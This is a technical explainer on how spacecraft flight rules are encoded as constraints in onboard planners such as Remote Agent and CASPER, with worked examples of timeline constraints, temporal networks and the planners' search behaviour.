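# Flight rules as constraints in onboard spacecraft planners, and whether they can replace command review

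## Flight rules, command review and onboard planners

A flight rule is an operating restriction that commands to a spacecraft must respect. For example, a rule may limit how long an instrument stays on, or forbid firing the main thrusters while the spacecraft holds a precise pointing. Engineers collect these rules while they design and build a spacecraft, and operators check their commands against them before transmission. A few missions have also built such rules into an onboard planner, which is software on the spacecraft that chooses and schedules activities to meet goals. The planner uses a domain model that describes the spacecraft's activities, states and resources, and the constraints among them. It accepts only plans that satisfy those constraints. This raises the practical question of how much checking by operators on the ground such a planner makes unnecessary.

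Most of the flight experience comes from three NASA missions. Remote Agent, a package of planning, execution and diagnosis software, controlled the probe Deep Space 1 for two periods in 1999. Chien (2022), in *Formal Methods for Trusted Space Autonomy*, gives a total of about 48 hours, though Frost (2011), in *Challenges and Opportunities for Autonomous Systems in Space*, counts 29 hours of fully autonomous operation. The imaging satellite Earth Observing-1 (EO-1) carried a planner called CASPER from 2003, first as a short demonstration and then, until 2017, as part of the software that ran the mission. The Perseverance rover on Mars has used an onboard planner in primary operations since 5 October 2023 (Parjan and Gaines, 2024, *In OBP We Trust*).

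### Commands and the rules on them

A command is a single instruction to the spacecraft, such as switching on an instrument or starting a recording. It usually includes parameters, such as the new orientation in a command to turn the spacecraft. Operators mostly send commands as a command sequence, which is a timed list for later execution. During the cruise between planets, one sequence may last several weeks or even months, according to NASA's *Chapter 15*, the cruise chapter of its spaceflight primer. Close to a flyby target, a very long list of commands may run in a few hours.

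System engineers write the flight rules, usually in a spreadsheet or database. Barringer, Havelund and colleagues print one full entry in *Checking Flight Rules with TRACECONTRACT*, for a rule that a radio amplifier must be on for 300 seconds before the transmitter's modulator comes on. The entry gives the reason (the amplifier needs that long to warm up), the subsystem, the mission phases in which the rule holds, and a severity class. This rule is class B, meaning that a violation would lose data needed for full mission success, but the mission could still meet its minimum success criteria. Not all flight rules, then, guard against the loss of the spacecraft, and some only record a preferred procedure. The documentation of *FRESH*, a rule checker from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, lists faults that engineers found before launch and never fully fixed as a typical origin of rules. A mission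 can have anywhere from hundreds to thousands of rules, according to the same documentation.

EO-1 had several kinds of rules. One was a time limit on Hyperion, an imager that records many narrow bands of the spectrum, which could stay on for no more than 19 minutes because of heat. The limit for the satellite's other main instrument, the Advanced Land Imager, was 60 minutes. Another rule forbade a combination of states. The spacecraft was not to manoeuvre while its instrument covers were open, since a turn could expose the instruments to the sun. *Validating the Autonomous EO-1 Science Agent* (Cichy, Chien and colleagues, 2004) uses a resource limit as a worked example: the onboard recorder could hold at most 63 files, so a new recording could start only if its files would fit within that limit.

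Checking the Hyperion rule mostly means pairing each "on" command with the next "off" command and subtracting the times. For the rule about covers, the checker has to work out two states at the same moment, and neither need appear in the command being checked. For the recorder, it has to keep a running count, starting with the files already there when the sequence began. Other rules cannot be settled from a sequence. Barringer and colleagues include one from NASA's lunar missions that forbids powering on an instrument when any temperature sensor reads below −20 °C. Compliance depends on the readings when the command executes, perhaps days after the check.

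### Review before uplink

In command review, people and ground software check commands before uplink (transmission to the spacecraft). Engineers and instrument scientists submit timed requests, which a sequence team merges into one list. A ground program then expands and tests the list. One such program, SEQ_GEN, generates the commands, predicts their effects on the spacecraft and warns of rule violations, after which the designer edits the sequence and runs it again (Tech Briefs, *Software for Sequencing Spacecraft Actions*). For critical events at JPL, *Preliminary Report on Mission Design and Operations for Critical Events* (Hayden and Tumer, 2005) lists further steps: trial runs on a testbed under normal and abnormal conditions, an internal review, a walkthrough with outsiders, and approval by the operations manager, who must also approve any waiver of a flight rule. Some manual checks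 are simple. For IBEX, a NASA satellite that studies the boundary of the solar system, reviewers use the command approval checklist (IBEX, 2020) to confirm that the commands bringing the payload down to standby take about 23 minutes to run and end an hour and a half before the thrusters become available. Review catches broken rules, but it can also catch a mistaken intention, such as a manoeuvre with the wrong inputs, which may break no rule. Simulation and testbed runs can also expose surprising interactions between commands that are harmless on their own.

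Most flight rules have the form "do not send command X in condition Y". A program can easily find command X, but condition Y is often hard to encode. Someone on shift may be able to settle it at once, knowing whether the spacecraft is in safe mode or whether something odd happened that day. JPL therefore uses its checker as a filter. If command X appears nowhere in the day's load, the program can dismiss the rule without human review, which reduces perhaps thousands of rules to some 20 to 50 that a person must judge. These remaining rules depend on the spacecraft's situation, so a planner with access to live data might handle them better, but they are also the hardest to write into a model. The checker does not simulate, and it reads the time stamps of only one sequence at a time, so it is a poor guide when several sequences run in parallel.

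Command review also misses errors. After commanding anomalies on Mars Global Surveyor, Stardust, Mars Odyssey and Genesis, JPL examined its whole uplink process, and NASA's *Lessons Learned* (2005) credits the resulting nine recommendations with a lower rate of command errors on later missions. The two most important were to give each command a clear and unique identifier and to train flight teams periodically. Both address human slips, such as NASA's example of an operator picking the wrong command file from a set with similar names, and have little to do with flight rules.

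### Why missions wanted the rules on board

Contact with a spacecraft is intermittent. A satellite in low Earth orbit, such as EO-1, typically has eight ten-minute contact opportunities a day, and some deep-space missions communicate once a week or once every several weeks. If a volcano erupts under EO-1, the satellite needs a plan for a second look before the ground team could write and review one. *Safe Agents in Space* (Tran, Chien and colleagues, 2005) gives this kind of rapid response as a main reason for flying the planner, along with being able to send down only the images worth having.

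A fixed script is enough even for a distant spacecraft when people can foresee the conditions well enough to write one. Muscettola, Nayak and colleagues (1998), in *The New Millennium Remote Agent*, cite the Cassini probe's entry into orbit around Saturn, which had to happen without human help because the planet would block the radio link. Cassini's operators prepared a fixed sequence for it and rehearsed a modified version aboard the spacecraft, with some activities left out. Frost reserves the word "automated" for systems like this, where people have made every choice in advance, and calls a system autonomous when it makes choices on board. Muscettola and colleagues argue, however, that over a long mission in a harsh environment, failures can combine in too many ways for anyone to work out every response beforehand.

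On Mars, the uncertainty is mostly routine. Perseverance's planner adjusts to temperature swings, battery performance, and activities that fail or end earlier or later than expected (JPL, 2025). A fixed sequence can only handle these by including margin. Suppose a drive normally takes 40 minutes but could take 70. Any activity that must not overlap with the drive has to wait until minute 70, and the energy budget has to cover all 70 minutes, so on an ordinary day 30 minutes and the energy reserved for them are wasted. Rover operators long worked this way, using what Parjan and Gaines describe as conservative models and constrained schedules.

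An onboard planner can use the actual state of the battery and the actual end of the drive. But because it writes the commands on the spacecraft, people on the ground have no finished sequence to review before it runs. They can still check the goals they send up, and they can check the planner and its model without time pressure. The flight rules therefore have to be on board, where the planner chooses the commands.

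### Planner, executive and flight software

The usual design has three layers. On EO-1, the top layer was the planner, which worked on a scale of tens of minutes. It scheduled activities such as observations and downlinks, each of which could represent tens or hundreds of commands, and predicted the spacecraft's states and resources to check whether the activities would fit.

The executive, the layer below it, turns planned activities into commands and monitors their effects. EO-1's executive worked on a scale of seconds. It checked each command's prerequisites just before issuing it, then checked that the command had arrived and had the intended effect. It had detailed information about the current state but generally did not project future states.

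The bottom layer is the flight software that operates the hardware. It includes fault protection, which rejects dangerous commands or puts the spacecraft into a safe state until people on the ground can intervene. On EO-1, fault protection treated commands from the executive the same way as real-time commands from the ground. Tran and colleagues concede that fault protection is "not foolproof", and they did not want to command the spacecraft into a hazard even where they believed fault protection would save it. It also cannot detect some errors. *Command Errors*, a page of developer documentation for ground software, gives wrong inputs to manoeuvres and wrong observation times as examples.

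An example from Muscettola and colleagues shows why the layers are not interchangeable. While a camera takes a picture, the spacecraft must hold its attitude and keep the main engine off, because engine vibration would spoil the image. A planner can schedule the picture and the engine burn at different times. An executive that finds the engine running can only delay the picture, and by then the target may be out of view. The division of work between layers varies across systems. Remote Agent had a separate component for diagnosing failures, while Perseverance's planner can adjust a plan during execution. Chien regards this as partly taking over the job of an executive.

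### What "correct by construction" covers

CASPER identified conflicts, the points where a candidate plan violated a constraint in the model, and changed the plan until none remained. Remote Agent's planner built its plans from statements of what must accompany each activity, and when. Both planners' plans are correct by construction, meaning that the way the software generates them ensures they satisfy every constraint in the model, provided the software works as designed.

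This guarantee covers only the relation between a plan and a model. For the plan to be safe, the model must also capture the written flight rules, and those rules must capture the real hazards. With the 19-minute limit on Hyperion, for example, a planner could keep every observation to 19 minutes by its own count and still break the rule if the modeller had forgotten to include the time the instrument spends on for calibration. It could also keep to the limit exactly and still damage the instrument if an ageing detector had begun to overheat after 15 minutes. Improving the planning algorithm would not prevent either failure. Tran and colleagues limit their own aim to redundant means of enforcing "all known spacecraft operations constraints".

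When Cichy and colleagues tested EO-1's software, they set out to show that CASPER's plans were consistent with its model and with the executive's, and that the executive issued no command that violated the spacecraft's constraints. They treated the accuracy with which both models encoded the operational and safety constraints as a separate item to verify. An example in their paper illustrates why. According to both the text and a comment in the printed model, Hyperion's cover must be open for a calibration, but the constraint directly beneath the comment requires the cover status to be "closed". This may be a slip in the printed example, or the status value may have had some special meaning. Taken literally, though, the constraint would lead a planner to schedule every calibration with the cover shut, and the plan would still be consistent with the model. The executive's check would not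 catch the error, because the team's code generator derived the check from the same constraint.

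## How a flight rule becomes a constraint on timelines

Flight rules usually specify which commands operators must not send, and when. Remote Agent's planner instead used a model that listed what each part of the spacecraft could be doing over an interval of time, and what the rest of the spacecraft had to be doing before, during or after that interval. To encode a flight rule, an engineer therefore had to restate a prohibition on commands as a requirement on these intervals.

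### State variables, timelines and tokens

A state variable is an attribute of the spacecraft that changes over time, such as the state of its engine or its attitude (the direction it points). The planned history of a state variable is its timeline, which the planner divides into intervals called tokens. Suppose a spacecraft holds attitude A, turns to attitude B, and then holds B while its engine fires. The attitude timeline has three tokens (hold A, turn from A to B, hold B), and the engine timeline has two (idle, thrusting).

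Jónsson, Morris and colleagues (2000), in *Planning in Interplanetary Space*, write a token as

T = ⟨v, P(x), s, e⟩

Here v is the state variable, P is the activity or state that occupies the interval, and x is the set of P's parameters, such as the direction of thrust. The start and end times are s and e, with s no later than e. During planning, any of these can remain a range of possible values. A constraint can also relate them within a single token. For example, the time a camera needs to take a picture depends on the brightness of the target and the choice of filter, so a constraint links e − s to those two parameters.

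The same notation covers activities and lasting states, so an engineer can attach a rule to "the camera is ready" as easily as to "the camera takes a picture". The timelines in a finished plan also have no gaps, so every state variable has exactly one value at every moment. Engineers can therefore restate prohibitions as requirements. In *Next Generation Remote Agent Planner*, Jónsson, Morris and colleagues do this for the rule against taking pictures while the engine runs. Since the engine is always in some state, they can require every interval of picture-taking to lie within an interval in which the engine is off.

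### The compatibility

A compatibility is the full set of such requirements for one token. Jónsson and colleagues define it in three steps:

G_T = Γ₁ ∨ Γ₂ ∨ … ∨ Γₙ

Γᵢ = Γᵢ,₁ ∧ Γᵢ,₂ ∧ …

Γᵢ,ⱼ = there exists a token Tⱼ such that γᵢ,ⱼ holds between T and Tⱼ

G_T is the compatibility of token T. ∨ means "or", so the plan must satisfy at least one of the alternatives Γ₁ to Γₙ. ∧ means "and", so an alternative is satisfied only when all its parts are. Each part Γᵢ,ⱼ requires the plan to contain another token Tⱼ, and γᵢ,ⱼ is the condition on how T and Tⱼ must relate. For example, a token for sending data to Earth might have two alternatives. One would require a token in which the main antenna points at Earth. The other would require two tokens, one in which a smaller antenna is on and one in which the data rate is low.

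In principle, γ could be any condition on the two tokens. To keep the computation fast, Remote Agent's planner allowed only two kinds. One kind requires parameters to be equal, for example that the direction of thrust matches the direction the spacecraft points. The other limits the time between the start or end of one token and the start or end of the other. Engineers write these limits with named relations. If token T is "contained_by" token U, then U starts no later than T and ends no earlier. If T "meets" U, then U starts at the moment T ends, and "met_by" is the reverse. Numbers can tighten a relation. For example, if T is "before[10,20]" U, then T ends at least 10 and at most 20 time units before U starts.

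A rule checker on the ground can only accept or reject a finished sequence, but a planner can also use a compatibility to generate part of the plan. If the planner has placed a thrusting token and finds no token that holds the right attitude, it can add one, and then add a turn to reach that attitude. *Remote Agent Experiment* (Bernard, Dorais and colleagues, 2000) presents this as an advantage over traditional flight rules, which are used to check command sequences but not to generate them.

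The planner also cannot schedule any activity for which the model has no compatibility. In an example from Jónsson and colleagues, the model has one set of constraints for small turns and another for large turns that need thrusters. A small turn with thrusters falls under neither set, so the planner cannot schedule it. This default keeps activities that the modeller forgot out of the plan, but it does not catch missing requirements.

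### Four rules as constraints

Bernard and colleagues print the entry for thrusting with Deep Space 1's ion engine. It requires the thrusting token to be contained within a token for holding a constant attitude, with the same heading in both. If thrusting lasts from s to e and the hold from s′ to e′, then s′ ≤ s and e ≤ e′. The entry also requires a standby token for the engine immediately before and after thrusting, so the planner cannot schedule thrust straight from a cold engine.

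For turns, the relation is "meets". A turn from attitude A to attitude B must begin exactly when a hold of A ends, and a hold of B must begin exactly when the turn ends. The model calls two external functions to handle the geometry of turning. They use A, B and the start time to calculate how long the turn will take and whether it is legal, and a hold can follow only a legal turn. The rules for which turns are legal are therefore in the code of those functions, and an engineer who reads only the model cannot check them.

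EO-1's Hyperion imager can stay on for at most 19 minutes at a time. If it is on from s to e, in minutes, the constraint is e − s ≤ 19. This is about the simplest rule a planner can enforce, because it constrains only one interval, or token, on the timeline.

A power limit is harder to express because it depends on everything that happens at once. Suppose a spacecraft has 2,500 watts available and three activities that each need 900. Any two can run together, since they need 1,800 watts, but all three need 2,700. A constraint between pairs of tokens cannot express this, because no pair breaks the limit. The planner has to add up the demands of all activities that overlap at a given moment and compare the sum with the supply. Remote Agent's planner did this for every region of overlap, using a special kind of token that could overlap with others on the same timeline. Each of these tokens represented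 a demand for power, such as the 2,416 watts for thrusting in the printed entry.

### Simple temporal networks

Each of the timing rules above bounds the difference between two times. A set of such bounds is a simple temporal network, which *Temporal constraint networks* (Dechter, Meiri and Pearl, 1991) calls a "simple temporal problem". Its variables are time points X₁, X₂ and so on, here the starts and ends of tokens. Each constraint has the form a ≤ Xⱼ − Xᵢ ≤ b, with a single permitted range for each pair. The planner has to determine whether any assignment of times satisfies all the constraints together.

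One can answer this by drawing the network as a graph. Every upper bound Xⱼ − Xᵢ ≤ b becomes an arrow from Xᵢ to Xⱼ with length b. A lower bound a becomes an arrow in the opposite direction with length −a, because Xⱼ − Xᵢ ≥ a is the same as Xᵢ − Xⱼ ≤ −a. Adding the lengths along a chain of arrows is the same as adding the inequalities. If a chain returns to its starting point with a negative total, the constraints imply that a time point comes earlier than itself, which is impossible. Dechter and colleagues prove the converse, that a schedule exists if no loop has a negative length. The length of the shortest path from a reference time point to an event is then the event's latest possible time, and the length of the shortest path back, with its sign reversed, is the earliest.

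The calculation is fast compared with most planning problems. Hunsberger (2004) lists a standard shortest-path algorithm, Floyd–Warshall, whose running time grows with the cube of the number of time points, so a network with twice as many time points takes about eight times as long.

A planner adds constraints as it builds a plan, and updates the possible times after each one. This process, called constraint propagation, removes values that can no longer occur in any solution, which may in turn rule out values elsewhere. If a 10-minute turn must finish before thrusting starts, and thrusting must start by minute 30, the turn must start by minute 20. When a variable has no values left, the candidate plan cannot work. Propagation can miss a contradiction among constraints of arbitrary kinds, but for a simple temporal network it determines whether a schedule exists.

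In exchange for this speed, a simple temporal network cannot represent a choice between constraints. A rule that two activities must not overlap allows A before B or B before A, and each order requires a different network. The planner has to pick one order and try the other if the first fails. Remote Agent and CASPER searched through these choices in different ways.

### An example: two images 22 minutes apart

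The following example is illustrative. Only the 19-minute limit comes from EO-1. Scientists request two Hyperion images, the second exactly 22 minutes after the first, and the planner first tries to take both during one period with the instrument on. To keep the arithmetic short, treat each image as a single instant. Let N be the time at which Hyperion goes on, F the time at which it goes off, and A and B the times of the two images. In minutes, the constraints are:

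- F − N ≤ 19 (the flight rule)
- N − A ≤ 0 (the instrument is on by the first image)
- A − B ≤ −22 (the second image comes at least 22 minutes after the first)
- B − F ≤ 0 (the instrument is still on at the second image)

When the constraints are added, each variable appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so the left side is 0. The right side is −3. This gives 0 ≤ −3, so no schedule satisfies all the constraints. In the graph, they form a loop from N to F to B to A and back to N with length −3.

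Propagation finds the same contradiction step by step. If the first image is at minute 0 and the second is at minute 22, Hyperion must turn on at minute 0 or earlier, so the flight rule requires it to be off by minute 19. But the second image requires it to stay on until at least minute 22, so no value for F remains.

Moving the start of the on period does not help, so the planner has to change the tokens in the plan. It can drop one image or switch Hyperion off and on again between them. For example, the instrument could be on from minute −2 to minute 2 and again from minute 18 to minute 24. Both periods are well below 19 minutes, and the new network is consistent.

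That solution works only if there is no minimum time between uses. If another rule required Hyperion to stay off for 30 minutes, the second period could not start before minute 30, and the planner would have to drop an image. Cichy and colleagues mention no such rule. Without one, the constraint e − s ≤ 19 also permits a plan in which the instrument is on for 19 minutes, off for one second, and on for another 19 minutes. An operator would probably object to that plan because one second off would hardly cool the instrument, but the planner would accept it unless the modeller had added a minimum off time or a temperature constraint.

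### The same rules in ASPEN's language

CASPER is the onboard version of ASPEN, a ground planner that JPL built. The EO-1 team wrote its model in ASPEN's language, whose basic unit is the activity. Each activity has a start, an end and a duration, and the modeller lists what it needs and what it changes.

Most of these entries are reservations. In the EO-1 code that Cichy and colleagues print, a Hyperion calibration contains the line `wrmwmode must_be "rec"`, which requires the recorder to be in record mode throughout the activity. The activity that starts a recording has `wrmwmode change_to "rec" at_end`, which puts the recorder into that mode when the activity ends. It also has `wrmtotfl use wfl`, which subtracts the number of files it will create (`wfl`) from the recorder's limited supply. Like compatibilities, reservations can lead the planner to add to the plan. If an activity needs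 an open aperture and the aperture is closed, the planner has to schedule another activity to open it.

Sherwood, Govindjee and colleagues, in *Using ASPEN to Automate EO-1 Activity Planning*, describe an early model of the satellite, written before launch, and explain the language line by line. State variables come with a list of permitted transitions. The Advanced Land Imager could go from off to idle, from idle to standby and from standby to taking data, and back the same way, so the planner could not switch it directly from off to taking data. The language divides resources by how activities use them up:

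- An atomic resource, such as an instrument, can serve only one activity at a time.
- A concurrency resource works in the same way but first has to become available, like a ground station for a downlink.
- A non-depletable resource, such as power from the solar array (600 watts in this model), is available again as soon as the activity ends.
- A depletable resource, such as battery energy or fuel, stays used up unless another activity restores it, and nothing restores fuel.

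The 19-minute rule takes the form of a decomposition, which breaks one activity into smaller ones with fixed relations between them. According to Cichy and colleagues, CASPER's high-level activity consists of a turn-on and a turn-off within the maximum separation. A sketch with invented names, in seconds, might look like this:

```
activity hyperion_period {
  int on_time = [1, 1140];
  decompositions = hyperion_on, hyperion_off
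    where hyperion_off starts_after
          start of hyperion_on by on_time;
};
```

The planner may choose any on_time up to 1,140 seconds (19 minutes). It cannot schedule a turn-on without its turn-off, because the turn-on is available only as part of this activity.

The table compares the two styles. The ASPEN versions of the first two rules are illustrative because EO-1 had no ion engine.

| Rule | As a compatibility | In ASPEN's language |
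|---|---|---|
| Thrust only while the attitude is held | Thrust token contained_by a hold with the same heading | Thrust activity reserves the attitude with must_be |
| Turn only between two held attitudes | Turn token met_by one hold and meets another | Turn activity needs the old attitude and has change_to for the new one |
| Hyperion on for at most 19 minutes | Bound on e − s in the "on" token | Decomposition into turn-on and turn-off, at most 1,140 seconds apart |
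| Power limit | Sum of overlapping demand tokens | Each activity reserves some watts of a non-depletable resource |

For these rules, the two styles can express much the same thing, but they differ in where a rule is attached. *A Generalized Timeline Representation, Services, and Interface for Automating Space Mission Operations* (Chien, Johnston and colleagues, 2012) describes compatibilities in EUROPA, a later planner, as logical implications: if one timeline is in a given state, the others must be in one of a set of compatible states. ASPEN's language is based on activities. A rule about a lasting state, such as "whenever the cover is open, the spacecraft does not turn", fits directly into a EUROPA compatibility for the open state. In ASPEN, the natural place for it is a reservation in every activity that turns the spacecraft, and a modeller who later adds a new kind of turn has to remember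 to include that reservation.

The activity style is, however, close to how operators already think. Sherwood and colleagues report that one of the engineers on the early EO-1 model, who had no knowledge of the planning software, wrote the model in three weeks. It was about 700 lines long, including comments.

The styles also treat time differently. Remote Agent's finished plans left start and end times as ranges so that the executive could shift them during execution. ASPEN gives every activity a fixed time because, according to Tech Briefs, the traditional software that executes command sequences cannot handle ranges. Fixed times make total resource use easier to compute, since the planner knows exactly which activities overlap. But when an activity runs late, the planner has to revise the plan.

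### Rules that fit badly

Remote Agent's model had 18 timelines. Jónsson and colleagues list a total of 48 constraints for its subsystems, far fewer than the flight rules of a typical mission. The comparison is rough because the experiment controlled only part of the spacecraft and one constraint may cover several rules. Still, some flight rules are hard to express as timeline constraints.

A compatibility links a token to particular other tokens, so it cannot directly limit a total that depends on the whole past history. Remote Agent's engineers faced this problem with the ion engine, because the planner had to schedule the right total amount of thrust in each planning period. They added a timeline that worked as a counter. In their example, the limit is 100 units of thrusting time. The first thrust lasts 40 units, and the token beside it on the extra timeline counts from 0 to 40. The next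 token counts from 40 to 80, which leaves 20 units for the last thrust. Each counter token starts from the previous total and adds the new duration, so a chain of local constraints enforces the global limit.

This works when a single number can summarise the history. Temperature and battery charge are harder. Chien and colleagues point out that on EO-1, the warm-up time for both instruments depended on how warm they still were from earlier imaging. A model can include a formula for this, but the planner then relies on a predicted temperature. Sherwood and colleagues described the power supply as difficult to model in the language they had at the time. Activities draw on the battery in the Earth's shadow and on both battery and solar array in partial light, and the battery charges and discharges in complex cycles.

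Planners of this kind often let engineers link in their own code for such cases. This makes the model more accurate, but it moves the rule from a line that an operator can read into a program that an operator probably cannot. In ASPEN, a facility called generalized timelines handles complex states and resources. *Flight Software Issues in Onboard Automated Planning*, by Tran, Chien and colleagues, reports that the EO-1 team removed this facility from the flight version of CASPER because the experiment did not need it and memory was short.

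Other rules concern details that the planner's model leaves out. JPL's list of common flight-rule patterns includes "do not send command X with arguments Y" and "do not send command X within Y seconds of command Z". If X and Z are both inside one CASPER activity, the model has no separate tokens to attach the rule to. The modeller can leave the rule to the executive or split the activity further. In EO-1's model, for example, the instrument settings come 4.5 seconds before an image starts and Hyperion's covers open 28.5 seconds before it. However, each added level of detail gives the planner more to schedule, and one science observation already consisted of more than 78 activities.

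An entry in a rule book can also contain more than a constraint. *Constraint and Flight Rule Management for Space Mission Operations*, by Barreiro, Chachere and colleagues, includes an International Space Station rule that amateur radios must be off during spacewalks because they can interfere with the radio links to the spacesuits. A related planning rule sets aside five minutes for the crew to switch them off. These rules are easy to translate into timeline constraints. A "radios off" token contains the spacewalk, and a five-minute switch-off token meets the "radios off" token. The entry also applies only from a certain flight onwards, which a modeller can handle by adding the constraint for the right flights. But it also has a mark that requires controllers to coordinate with Russia, which is an instruction to people and does not belong on a timeline.

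Waivers cause a different problem, because a planner discards every plan that breaks a hard constraint, whatever the reason. If engineers foresee an exception, they can add it to the compatibility as another alternative, or add a state variable for the mission phase and make the rule depend on it. For an unforeseen exception, they would have to change the model or command the spacecraft directly, which Remote Agent still let operators do. Changing the rule itself can be slow. On the Space Station, a change to an approved rule requires a formal request, and someone then has to update the planning tools by hand.

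Rules that call for judgement are hard to model because of their conditions. A condition can appear in the model only if it has a state variable with defined values and the software can determine the variable's present value, as with "the recorder is in record mode." A condition such as "the instrument has been behaving oddly" meets neither requirement. An engineer can replace it with a measurable one, such as an electrical current above a certain threshold, but the planner will then enforce that threshold even when an operator would have decided otherwise.

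### Hard constraints and preferences

When a flight rule only records a preferred procedure, the modeller has to decide whether to make it a hard constraint, which every plan must satisfy, or a preference, which the planner uses to rank valid plans. If "avoid using more than 80 percent of the recorder" is a hard constraint, the planner will reject an image of an erupting volcano that would fill the recorder to 81 percent. If it is a preference, the planner can take the image, but 20 percent of the recorder is no longer guaranteed to be free when needed.

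ASPEN supports both hard constraints and soft preferences. Users can score activities and express preferences, such as one about the maximum use of a resource, and then compare schedules by total score. The EO-1 team also left this function out of the flight version of CASPER, so a soft rule had to become a hard constraint or play no part in how the onboard planner scored plans.

In Remote Agent, preferences were mostly instructions for the search, such as to place a new token as early as possible. Jónsson and colleagues wanted the model to describe only what was possible, and the search instructions to specify what was desirable. They found this separation hard to maintain. Some constraints were logically correct but made planning too slow, so the team added variables to the model solely to steer the search. An engineer who compares such a model with the list of flight rules will find entries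 that match no rule, and has to work out which of them protect the spacecraft.

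## How Remote Agent built plans inside its rules

Remote Agent's planner started from a set of goals and an initial state, which the executive supplied by predicting the spacecraft's state when the plan would begin. Operators stored the goals in a mission profile. According to Bernard and colleagues, the profile for the flight experiment held only two goals: spend an hour a day determining the spacecraft's orbit, and run the ion engine for at most 12 hours. The planner then had to fill every timeline for the whole planning period and include the other tokens that each token's compatibility required.

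### The planning cycle

At first, each timeline held a single token for the initial state. The goals entered as floating tokens, which have no position on a timeline yet. The planner kept this unfinished plan in a database together with a list of its flaws, the decisions that were still open. Jónsson and colleagues distinguish four kinds of flaw:

- An unbound variable still has several possible values, such as the choice of camera filter. The planner narrows the range, often to one value.
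- A floating token needs a place. The planner inserts it between two neighbouring tokens on a timeline.
- An open disjunction is a compatibility whose alternatives are still open. The planner picks one, and each requirement in it becomes a new flaw.
- An unsatisfied subgoal is a requirement for a companion token. The planner uses a suitable token already in the plan or adds a new one, which usually has requirements of its own.

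In each cycle, the planner takes one flaw, picks a way to resolve it, and propagates the resulting constraints. If propagation finds a contradiction, the planner returns to its most recent choice and tries another option. Otherwise it checks whether the plan is finished and, if not, takes the next flaw.

In an example with invented numbers, Deep Space 1 is pointing at Earth, with its engine on standby and its camera off. The goals are 15 minutes of thrust, during which the spacecraft must keep pointing at Earth, and 20 minutes of asteroid images, which must end by minute 60. The planner places the thrust at minutes 0 to 15, then the images, which need a camera that is ready and an attitude hold on the asteroid. To get the camera ready, the planner adds a "ready" token, which requires a "turning on" token directly before it. To get the attitude hold, it has to add a 30-minute turn, which cannot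 start before minute 15 and so ends at minute 45 at the earliest. But the images have to start by minute 40, so they have no possible start time.

The planner can resolve the contradiction by scheduling the thrust after the images. However, it undoes its choices in reverse order without identifying which one caused the contradiction, so it first tries other ways to arrange the turn, then other ways to get the camera ready, and only then moves the thrust. In a plan with hundreds of decisions, it could use up all its time on choices unrelated to the problem, which engineers call thrashing.

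### When a candidate counts as a plan

A plan can be finished while some decisions remain open. Remote Agent's planner, for example, left exact start and end times to the executive. A planner can leave more decisions open when the executive is more capable, but an executive that cannot reason at all needs every value filled in.

Jónsson and colleagues express this with a plan identification function, f, which describes what a particular executive can handle. For any candidate plan, f returns T if the executive can recognise it as executable, F if the executive can recognise it as not executable, and "?" otherwise. The planner returns a candidate that gets T, abandons one that gets F, and keeps working on one that gets "?". Adding detail to a candidate never changes an F, and can change a T only to an F. A candidate in which some token still lacks its required companions cannot get T.

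In the version that flew, the function f returned F when propagation found a contradiction. It returned T when there was no contradiction, every token had its companions, and every variable except the start and end times had a single value. Otherwise it returned "?". With everything but the times fixed, the remaining constraints formed a simple temporal network, so T meant that at least one schedule satisfied all the plan's constraints.

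### Soundness and completeness

The planner returns a candidate plan only when f gives T, so the planning process is sound, meaning that any plan it returns satisfies f. In the flown version, this meant that a finished plan obeyed the flight rules as encoded in the model.

Jónsson and colleagues also prove that the process is complete, meaning that it can find a plan if one exists. More exactly, for any valid plan P_T that extends the initial candidate P₀, the process can generate a valid plan P′ that extends P₀ and could become P_T with further detail.

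The proof uses an oracle that already has P_T and resolves every flaw to match it. For example, if the images come before the thrust in P_T, the oracle puts them first. Every candidate along the way can therefore still be extended to P_T. No candidate can get F, because P_T would then get F too, and P_T is valid. Finally, the process generates all the tokens in P_T. Every compatibility specifies what may come next on the same timeline, so the initial token leads to a second, and so on to the end of the plan.

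The process may stop before it reaches P_T, since f may already return T for a less detailed plan, so the theorem does not guarantee that the planner can produce every plan. It also sets no limit on how long the search takes. A real planner has no oracle, so it has to find the right choices by trial and backtracking. Remote Agent's planner returned the first plan it found.

### How search rules cost the planner its completeness

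The basic planner resolved most flaws in random order and with random choices. In theory it would find a plan if one existed, but it could not produce the plans that the flight needed. Before the flight, Muscettola and colleagues had argued that proofs that planning is very hard in the worst case should not deter engineers, because the hard cases seemed to be rare in practice. They expected a simple search with some heuristics to be fast enough. It was fast enough on Deep Space 1, but writing the heuristics took a great deal of work, which Jónsson and colleagues call "painful and error prone".

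Search-control rules determined which flaws the planner took first, which resolutions it tried, and in what order. For example, the camera could be ready only if it had just been turned on, so each "ready" token needed a "turning on" token. When a "ready" token lacked one, a rule made the planner first try to add it in the earliest possible gap. If that failed, the planner tried to use an existing token, then to push the requirement outside the planning period.

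A rule that only sets the order in which the planner tries options leaves them all available. But the team could also write rules that removed options, for instance by making the planner either schedule a token as early as possible or fail. In the example above, such a rule for thrust would stop the planner from trying to thrust after the images, so the planner would report failure even though a valid plan existed. The flown planner used this kind of pruning, so the completeness theorem no longer applied to it.

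Pruning could make the planner miss a plan but could not make it return one that broke a modelled rule, because it still returned only candidates for which f gave T. When the planner finds no plan, the spacecraft may lose a chance to observe something while it waits in standby. In tests of the final two-day scenario, the planner failed to find a plan at about 0.5 percent of the possible start times, and the team prepared procedures in case this happened in flight.

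The team put search advice inside the domain model by adding variables to steer the search, so that the planner would not need long searches for simple facts, such as whether a token was the first in a row of identical ones. A search rule set a variable's value, and constraint propagation then removed the unwanted options, just as it would for a flight rule. But the added variables made the model fragile and harder to inspect. When the team changed the scenario, the planner often could not find a plan within its time and memory limits.

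### The size of the problem

Besides its 18 state variables, the model had 42 procedure types, which are the kinds of activity or state that a token can hold. Jónsson and colleagues report that the planner explored 649 nodes (steps in the search) to build a plan with 154 tokens, 288 variables and 232 constraints. Even with perfect choices, it would have needed at least 64 percent as many nodes, about 415, so the search rules left rather little wasted work.

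The plans in flight were smaller. Bernard and colleagues report 50 to 80 tokens and 90 to 134 constraints, with 15 to 25 activities for the executive. Each plan still took 50 to 90 minutes to generate. The processor ran at 25 MHz according to Jónsson and colleagues, or 20 MHz according to Nayak, Bernard and colleagues in *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment*. Either way, it was at least ten times slower than a desktop computer of the time, and Remote Agent could use no more than 45 percent of it. Because planning took so long, each plan could reserve time for the planner to prepare the next one while the spacecraft carried out the current one.

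### Planning experts

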